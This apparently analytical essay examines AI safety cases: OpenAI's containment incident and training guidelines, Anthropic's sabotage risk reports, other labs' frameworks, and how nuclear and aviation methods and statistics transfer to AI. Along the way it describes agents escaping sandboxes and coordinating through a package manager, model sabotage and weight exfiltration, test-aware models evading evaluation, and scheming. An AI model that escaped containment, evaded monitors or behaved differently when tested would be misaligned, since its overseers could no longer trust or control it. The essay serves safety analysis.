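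OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. It restarted on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause. By then it had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This testing gave better evidence about containment than a paper review would have. It is weaker evidence that few flaws remain, because that depends on how good the agents were at finding them and how long they searched. Confidence is also a poor condition for restarting, because nobody outside the company can check whether it has been met. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further holes in OpenAI's internal systems, and that they had not verified the fixes.

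### What OpenAI now asks of a training run

OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training have three parts. The fullest press account is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

In the first part, on technical safeguards, OpenAI asks for evidence about alignment training (making the model behave as its developer intends), containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and automated tools should check the training data, and agents should look for badly designed tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. The developer should also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of security around the model, constant attempts to break them, and tamper-proof records of everything agents do in training, testing and internal use. For monitoring, it wants a system that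 catches nearly all known kinds of bad behaviour.

Each priority alert now has a deadline, and the training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. In August, OpenAI had relied on staff to stop the activity. An engineer could presumably still keep a run going by acknowledging an alert without resolving the problem.

The second part covers operations. Once the team has written its safety case, someone else looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and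 Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

The third part is about investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Researchers should look for the root cause by experiment, for example by removing one part of the training and seeing whether the behaviour still develops. Staff can ask to see the raw transcripts. OpenAI says it should warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) highlights the requirement that the company be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other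 models, so a misaligned model can affect its successors long after the company has stopped using it.

Much of this matches the method that safety case researchers recommend. The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and the plan to pause covers what would reopen the case. But 卜's account doesn't include a level of risk above which a run may not go ahead. Without one, three executives with vetoes could each apply a different standard, or one of them could change standards when a competitor is about to release something. The guidelines are also instructions for writing a safety case, so an outsider can't judge from them whether any particular run was safe. According to the press reports in September, the guidelines were still being put into practice.

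On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. It prioritizes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at release. This at least closes the gap in scope that the July incident exposed.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has come closer to a safety case for particular models. In October 2025, it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, covering the models it had in use that summer, mainly Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems, on its own initiative, to tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic's top-level claim was that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low,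 but not completely negligible.

The argument combines three of the families of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it wasn't capable enough to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would make success even less likely. It then considered specific ways the model could cause disaster: deliberately doing poor work on safety research, planting a hidden flaw in a future model, copying its own weights to another computer, or skewing decisions inside a government that used it. For each, Anthropic explained why it thought the danger was small.

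This has most of the parts of a safety case, with evidence from behavioural tests and experience of using the model. But the three lines of defence are less independent than they look. A model that could hide its intentions from a monitor could probably also hide them in the tests Anthropic relies on to show that the model has no bad intentions. If the company is wrong about the model's abilities, all three lines are weaker.

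An internal Anthropic team and METR reviewed the pilot, and the company published their reviews alongside it. Anthropic meant the pilot as practice for the "affirmative case" that its policy would require for more capable models.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words, as very low but not negligible. The evidence had become harder to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests for dangerous autonomy. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. In April, it judged the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be very low but higher than for previous models. "Very low" evidently covers more than one level of risk, and unless Anthropic defines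 its upper limit, the company's models could become steadily more dangerous without it having to change the phrase.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic also changed what happens when safeguards are inadequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment in that case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework since 2023, had been the best-known example. Under it, the company would pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

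In the third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment to pause unilaterally. It separated the steps it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The science of testing had left it unsure whether some models had crossed a threshold, governments had not passed the rules it had hoped its example would encourage, and some safeguards for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also argued that if the most careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

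Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm.

A safety case is about one system, so it can't rest on Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would do little to slow the field, even though that argument is probably right. An oil company in the North Sea could not get its platform accepted by pointing out that a rival would drill anyway. Anthropic's old policy was supposed to make the company stop if its safety argument failed. The company now explains the risk in more detail and more often, then decides for itself what to do about it. The new reports may well be better safety documents than any produced under the old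 policy, yet constrain the company's decisions less.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind carries out a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The purpose of the review is to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The company also tests its models for early signs of these capability levels. The framework's third version, from September 2025, extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

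That put one kind of internal deployment within Google DeepMind's scope ten months before the Hugging Face incident. The review still begins only once a model has reached a critical level, so a model whose abilities the company underestimates would be missed, as happened with monitoring at OpenAI. Google DeepMind also decides internally whether a safety case is good enough, and it mostly publishes summaries of test results with its models. Outsiders can see that a model stayed below a threshold but can't follow the whole argument that it is safe.

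Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, bases its thresholds on outcomes, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a biological weapon. If a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about, and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company commits to stopping development. If the model would only make the outcome significantly easier, Meta keeps it inside the company until it has reduced the risk. The "uniquely" condition is hard to meet, because a dangerous model would no longer meet it once a competitor released a similar one.

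In August 2025, xAI published a Risk Management Framework with numerical targets. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the harmful requests in its tests, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. These targets are easy to check, unlike a target of "very low". But a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would meet the MASK target, and xAI would still have to explain why that model is safe enough to release.

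The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Top claim | Stage covered | Quantified? | Who reviews it | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Release; development too at the Critical level | No | Internal advisory group; leadership decides and a board committee oversees | A model reaching High or Critical without adequate safeguards |
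| OpenAI, training guidelines (2026) | Left to each run's safety case | Frontier reinforcement learning | Deadlines for alerts, but no stated limit on risk | Author of a dissent report, then senior leaders | One veto, an unanswered priority alert, or a flaw that invalidates the case |
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report (2025) | Sabotage risk is very low but not completely negligible | Models in use, inside and outside the company | No | Internal team and METR | Evidence of dangerous goals, greater ability to sabotage, or weaker safeguards |
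| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 report (2026) | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Models in use, inside and outside the company | No | Anthropic, with outside review in some circumstances under the new policy | Anthropic's own judgement, with no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Risk is at a manageable level | External launch and some large internal deployments | No | Internal governance bodies | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case |
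| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | The model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome | Development and release | No | Internal leadership | Risk that Meta can't reduce |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Test scores stay within set limits | Mainly release | Test scores only | Mainly internal | Scores outside the limits |

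## Which nuclear and aviation safety methods work for AI models?

OpenAI's training guidelines present aviation and nuclear power as a standard of rigour that AI developers will struggle to meet. Engineers in those industries rely on a few safety methods, each based on an assumption about the reactor or aircraft. Where that assumption also holds for an AI model, developers can use the method almost unchanged.

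### Hazard analysis and hazard logs

In a chemical or nuclear plant, a team goes through the design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. The team logs each hazard with its causes, safeguards and the person responsible, and keeps the entry open until someone has dealt with the hazard. The plant has a finite number of parts with known functions, so the team can tell when it has finished.

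A network with a trillion weights has no parts list to check for failures, and nobody can work out what would happen if each weight were too high. Developers have to start from the harms and work backwards. Clymer and colleagues suggest looking first for ways that each subsystem, such as an agent or the classifier that monitors it, could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then for ways that several could cause one together. The second step would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident. According to *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026), the agents built a message board out of an internal package manager, a service that supplies software to other computers. An analysis of one agent in one sealed environment would probably have missed this.

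The hazard log carries over easily to AI models because it only requires people to record the hazards they notice and someone to act on them.

### Design-basis accidents and safety margins

Reactor designers work from a fixed list of accidents that the plant has to survive, called design-basis accidents. One is a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. If that happens, American rules require the metal around the fuel to stay below 1,204°C, hundreds of degrees below its melting point. Aircraft designers also use a margin. A wing has to carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

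Such margins work because physics connects the measurement to the failure. A wing that can bear a heavy load can also bear a lighter one. The list of accidents to plan for is less dependable, even for reactors. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one in March 2011 was about 14 metres high.

Safety margins are harder to set for AI models than for aircraft because a test score is a poor substitute for a measured load. If a model scores 40% on a hacking test and the developer has set the danger line at 60%, nobody knows how much more ability the model would need to reach that line, and better scaffolding or a larger token allowance might close the gap within hours. A model may also fail an easy task and pass a hard one, whereas a wing that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one.

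A design-basis list is more useful for the environment that holds the model. A developer could require every test environment to withstand, say, a week-long attack by a thousand cooperating agents with the skills of a professional hacker. That would be a minimum standard, because the agents might try something not on the list.

### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers assume that every safeguard will fail at some point, so they put another behind it. International practice has five layers of protection. Good design prevents faults, control systems catch the ones that occur, emergency systems handle accidents, further measures limit the damage if the core melts, and evacuation plans protect people outside the site.

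Three safety layers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million only if their failures are independent. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the flood then disabled most of the backup generators and much of the equipment that distributed their electricity.

An AI developer can also layer its safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its actions, and cutting it off from the internet. These layers work well against ordinary mistakes, such as an engineer leaving a port open. They are less reliable against an attacker or a model that is trying to get past them, particularly if the filter and the monitor are similar language models with the same weaknesses. Combining safeguards that fail for different reasons addresses this problem. For example, a model with no physical network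 connection stays offline even if a persuasive argument gets past the classifier.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Engineers often call the British duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A duty holder may stop only when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate. This rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed.

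The gross disproportion test favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose a new valve would prevent harm worth £1 million over its lifetime. Under an ordinary analysis, the operator wouldn't buy it for £2 million. Under the gross disproportion test, the operator probably has to buy it at that price, though not at £50 million. The law fixes no ratio of cost to benefit, but nuclear inspectors expect a larger one as the danger grows.

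The ALARP test assumes that people can roughly compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity looks infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They think ALARP eases this problem, because a duty holder may still deploy a system once the cost of further precautions becomes grossly disproportionate. It helps less than they suggest, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, and a developer that applied the test literally could never stop adding precautions. British regulators also set a ceiling above which a risk is normally unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and an AI regulator would need one too.

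ALARP is more helpful for decisions about single safeguards. A developer that wanted to save computing power by switching off a monitoring system like OpenAI's would have to show that the saving was grossly disproportionate to the added risk. Without ALARP, the safety team would have to show that the monitoring was worth the computing power it used.

### Integrity levels and assurance levels

A safety integrity level is a rating, from 1 to 4, of how dependable a safeguard has to be. For a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, engineers set the level by working out how much risk the valve must remove. A level 1 device may fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, while a level 4 device must fail less than one time in ten thousand.

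Aviation software is assigned a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it wouldn't affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives. Developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test whether every condition in every decision can change the result. Regulators accept evidence that developers followed this process in place of a failure probability for the software, which the standard doesn't provide.

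Feakins and colleagues see Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a possible equivalent to integrity levels, and would like industry standards for the hazards behind them. They acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. The resemblance is also only partial, because a capability level describes how dangerous a model is, while an integrity level describes how well the protection has to work. Developers' policies mostly lack this second kind of requirement. A developer could set one by deciding, for instance, that the filter on a given class of model may miss no more than one harmful request in a thousand.

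The aviation method does not work for the model, because no requirement corresponds to a particular group of weights that an engineer could inspect. But the sandbox, activity logs and shutdown mechanism are ordinary software, which developers could build to aviation standards now if they accepted slower development.

### Control of changes

The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant began when staff replaced a cracked reactor vessel with a temporary pipe, without calculating whether the pipe could take the strain. Nuclear operators now sort each proposed change by how badly it could affect safety and review it accordingly before work starts. Aircraft manufacturers need a regulator's approval for major changes to a certified design.

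Retesting only the parts of a system that a change affects assumes that an engineer can tell which parts those are. Further training of an AI model can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model also began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. A developer therefore can't retest only the ability it meant to change and has to repeat most of the safety tests after each round of training. This is expensive for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

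The record-keeping methods used in nuclear and aviation safety work for AI models. A developer can log every version of a model and its filters, and require a review before anyone changes either.

### Incident reports and accident investigation

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. It removes the names before passing on the lessons. Pilots have less to fear from NASA than from the aviation regulator, because NASA doesn't license them. The regulator also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

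The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent future ones. Litigants cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board is independent of the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions.

Incident reporting and investigation depend more on people than on the machine. Staff have to notice problems and feel safe reporting them, and investigators have to be able to get the evidence. All of this is possible at an AI company. Investigators could even run the same model from the same starting point thousands of times, which aviation investigators cannot do with a crash. However, the developer holds the transcripts, and METR and Redwood Research, as private organisations, had no legal power to demand them from OpenAI. Lessons about one model may also be out of date within months, though lessons about badly sealed test environments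 should last longer.

| Method | What it assumes | Verdict for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers can list the parts and what each does | Partly works, starting from a list of harms that may be incomplete |
| Hazard log | People record hazards and someone must act | Works |
| Design-basis accidents | The worst plausible accidents are known | Useful as a minimum standard for containment |
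| Fixed safety margins | Physics connects the measurement to the failure | Fails for test scores |
| Defence in depth | The layers fail for different reasons | Works against mistakes, less well against a capable attacker or model |
| ALARP | People can roughly compare risk and cost | Works for single safeguards; needs a ceiling for catastrophes |
| Integrity and assurance levels | Engineers can specify and trace what each part does | Works for the software around the model, fails for the weights |
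| Control of changes | The effects of a change are predictable | Records work, but each retraining needs broad retesting |
| Confidential reporting | Staff notice problems and feel safe reporting them | Works |
| Independent investigation | Investigators can get the evidence | Works if the developer has to hand it over |

### Arguing from how the model was made

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed too little from these industries. They list 13 documents, from research sketches to company policies, and note that none of the AI safety case research they cite had been formally peer reviewed. They would prefer developers to base their safety arguments on decisions made throughout development rather than on test results from a finished model.

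Such decisions might include filtering information about weapons out of the pretraining data, or asking, before building a new kind of model, whether people would be able to read its reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because choices made at one stage affect the next. They criticise AISI researchers for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest these arguments matter more for more capable systems, because people depend more on a careful organisation when they understand the model less. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, since OpenAI missed warnings that a more careful organisation might have acted on.

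The paper's case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal are two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites published research as evidence for every control. The notation also lets the writer mark how confident they are in a claim and which parts still need evidence.

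In the paper's more detailed treatment of the weapons risk, the pretraining data is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant information. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse most dangerous requests. Some still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Someone senior then has to accept the remaining risk in writing, along with any side effects, such as the greater tendency to flatter users that training on human ratings can cause.

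This is a better record than a list of test scores because a reviewer can see what the developer tried and which risks it accepted. But the underlying evidence still comes mostly from testing. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. However, a model that recognises tests could lower those percentages without changing its goals. An aerospace engineer who thickens a turbine blade can rely on a theory of how metal breaks as well as on test results, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a model's goals.

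### Where does the system end?

Long (2026) takes this point further in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, arguing that anyone who applies the standard methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He thinks these are the same problems that researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with what an agent is and how it reasons and acts. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work.

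A safety engineer begins by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, the safety case omits some risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. The engineer then specifies the operating conditions, such as dry motorways in daylight for a self-driving car. After that, the engineer usually considers only harm from the system's intended use, not from deliberate abuse.

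For a capable agent, it is hard to define the system, its operating conditions and its intended use. Autio asks what "the agent" was in the Hugging Face incident. It could have been the weights, one running copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies that shared discoveries through the message board, and the company would have something different to fix in each case. The operating conditions also changed, because OpenAI had meant the models to work without internet access and they found a way around the controls. A developer can hardly consider only the intended use and leave out abuse, since criminals are one of its main worries and the model itself might work against it.

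*Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* raises a related doubt about whether strong safety assurances are possible for a system not designed for formal verification (mathematical proof that it behaves as specified). Even if they are, the methods may not arrive in time.

Engineers can draw the boundary of a safety case by deciding who is responsible for what, without a theory of agency. OpenAI ran the models, the test environments and the package manager, so all of them belonged inside the boundary, whichever part one calls the agent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) argues that established norms, such as attention to context and effort in proportion to risk, apply to general-purpose models as well as narrow ones. It also calls for safety cases to deal specifically with new hazardous behaviour and with the open-ended settings in which companies deploy these models.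 If a developer can't describe the conditions its model will face, an engineer would say to restrict the model until the developer can describe them. On this view, an unfinished safety case still serves its purpose, because it shows that the system isn't ready.

A supporter of Long's position could reply that a boundary on paper is useful only if the developer can say what might cross it. Unlike a reactor, a capable agent may look for gaps in its safety case and find routes that no analyst listed. The more the agent's abilities exceed the analysts', the less trustworthy their list becomes. Restricting the model to conditions the analysts understand would help, but it would also remove much of what customers pay for.

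The engineers seem right about safety measures outside the model, since a developer can contain it, monitor it and investigate incidents without first settling what an agent is. Long's objection is much harder to answer once a developer claims that the model can be trusted without the restrictions, because the developer must then predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

### The calls to copy nuclear power

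This distinction also helps judge the public calls of autumn 2026 for AI companies to copy the nuclear industry. The best known came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and explained why in *The Atlantic* at the start of October. He was criticising a system he had helped to build. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* adds that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework.

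Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that its failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved. He wanted AI companies to adopt redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake couldn't lead to disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he later told NPR the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

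Press reports differed on what the former OpenAI employee was asking for. Chen's (2026) headline was *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, while Constantin's was that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A company could change how it runs itself immediately, without waiting for the legislation that regulation requires.

Redundancy is a good remedy for the failures Robinson had in mind. Over the summer, OpenAI left a model unmonitored and overlooked a warning, and a second, separate safeguard might have caught either mistake. Planning as slowly as nuclear operators do would be a bigger change. A nuclear operator can spend months preparing one significant modification, while OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a week.

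Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and that the AI industry hasn't even defined alignment. More layers of protection would help contain a badly aligned model, but they wouldn't show whether a model is badly aligned, and people in the nuclear industry don't know how to find that out either.

Three weeks later, Bhardwaj argued for self-regulation in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He says one AI company's recklessness can push the others to follow, and a serious accident could damage them all. He presents the nuclear industry as a blueprint for companies that want to act before they lose their credibility or end up in court, though he considers government regulation essential.

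The American nuclear industry organised itself after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But most operators were local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers. The nuclear operators also answered to a federal regulator that could shut a plant down. Around the time of Robinson's essay, according to Japan Today, leading AI executives left a White House meeting committed to internal controls and outside analysts in place of government rules. That would copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation without its federal regulator.

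## Can the risk from an AI model be given a number?

Nuclear and aviation regulators define "safe enough" partly through numerical targets, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If developers could estimate the risk from a model as well as engineers estimate the risk from a reactor, a regulator could set a similar target for models. That would put an upper limit on the risk that a phrase like Anthropic's "very low" could describe.

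### Event trees, fault trees and targets

Engineers check a nuclear plant against a target by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they estimate how often each kind of accident will happen and add up the results. One of the two kinds of diagram they use, the event tree, starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, and the containment building leaks one time in 100 when the core overheats. Multiplying along the branches gives an overheated core once in a million years from this cause, and an escape of radiation once in 100 million years.

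A fault tree works backwards from a single failure to its causes. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 50. Both draw water through the same valve, which sticks six times in 10,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail (1/50 × 1/50, or four times in 10,000) or if the valve sticks. That adds up to the one in 1,000 in the event tree. The valve causes more than half of the failures, so adding a second valve would reduce the risk more than adding a third pump.

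The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for a reactor to suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If 100 reactors only just met this goal, we could expect one damaged core a century. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has numerical targets for the frequency of faults, for radiation doses and for risks to workers and the public, each with an upper and a lower level. For someone living near a nuclear site, the upper level is a one in 10,000 chance per year of dying from an accident there, and the lower level is one in a million. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a proposed British reactor, compares the design with the lower levels to support the claim that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

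Aviation's figure came from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided that rate among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of suffering a given failure. The requirement they quote excludes software faults.

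### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. The model may still fail occasionally, because a rare failure might not turn up in 3,000 runs. If the chance of failure is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would make this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

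If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at that rate would have about a one in 20 chance of passing the test, and if people used it ten million times a day, it would fail about 10,000 times a day.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on failures | At ten million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 a day |
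| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 a year |

The same rule works with hours in place of runs. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

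In 1993, two pairs of researchers independently looked for a way round this and didn't find one. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In their data, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six fixes. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini note, so engineers can trust it only after another long stretch without failures.

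Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a failure-free test should reassure someone who knows nothing else about a system. If the system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Anyone who concludes from this test that the system will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed that before the test.

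Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time drops from over a million years to 16 days. The mechanism that shuts down an AI model might qualify, but a chatbot used ten million times a day doesn't.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers can also reach a risk of one in a million by combining three independent safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 100. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a jailbreak that works on every filter. That cause occurs in 1 attack in 1,000 (1/10 × 1/100), so the three safeguards together miss about 1 in 1,000. Other combinations of failures add less than one in a million. Making the shared cause half as frequent would roughly halve the risk, but adding a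 fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change it.

Software engineers had hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail.

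Testing can reveal shared failures, but it can't show that they are as rare as aviation requires. If two versions of the software each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the real figure were once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see a shared failure. They might conclude that the system is a thousand times safer than it is.

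### How aviation certifies software

Aviation kept its target for the aircraft but judges software by how manufacturers develop it, using the assurance levels described earlier. According to Rushby (2017), the industry's standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and someone other than the developer has to check 33 of them. At level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, that falls to five of 26. The standard offers no guidance on models that predict reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

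Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object that a good process doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable product, and that the industry has collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices work. Their 1993 paper includes a simple calculation of how much confidence a track record justifies. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that the next one will succeed is 11 in 12. The targets have become harder to meet. Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in ten million demands, and the reactor proposed to follow it needed a system that would fail no more than once in a billion.

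Planes rarely crash, which supports aviation's approach. Strigini (2025) acknowledges the "remarkably safe operation" of scheduled airlines, but also recalls that Littlewood asked in the 1980s how a one-in-a-billion requirement had come to be claimed as fact in Airbus's sales talk. An AI developer that wanted regulators to certify its process would have a weaker case, because it has no comparable record of safe use to show that the process works.

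### What AI adds

Estimating a failure rate from tests assumes that the system stays the same and that the tests resemble real use. An aircraft's software may go unchanged for years, but an AI developer has to restart the count of tests after each round of training. The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 prompts reworded 100 times each, the upper limit on the failure rate could be closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

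Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. A failure that occurs in one ordinary conversation in a billion may occur every time for someone who knows the words that trigger it, and that person can publish them. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a worse measure of misuse risk than the time a red team needs to get past the safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues use in their misuse case.

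A model that can recognise tests is a more serious problem. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, even 11 billion clean test runs put no limit on how often it will misbehave in use. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as monitoring of real use or an understanding of the model's internal activity.

Someone or something also has to notice each failure. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the results were only as trustworthy as the test set-up and the check on each answer. AI developers can run millions of tests overnight, usually with another model grading the results. If the grader always misses a certain kind of failure, those failures are all counted as clean runs.

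A developer could still draw an event tree in which an agent tries to leave its test environment, the monitor misses the attempt, and staff respond too late. Estimating the probability of each event is harder. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records of how often agents try to escape, and any figure for one model may be wrong for the next. The tree may also omit a branch, such as one involving the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

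In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They found that established methods of risk analysis had so far been used comparatively little in frontier AI, where the technology changes so fast that scientific consensus is hard to reach. They name two proposals from 2025, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. They describe the unsolved problems and deliberately leave the solutions to others.

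### How confident should a reader be in a safety case?

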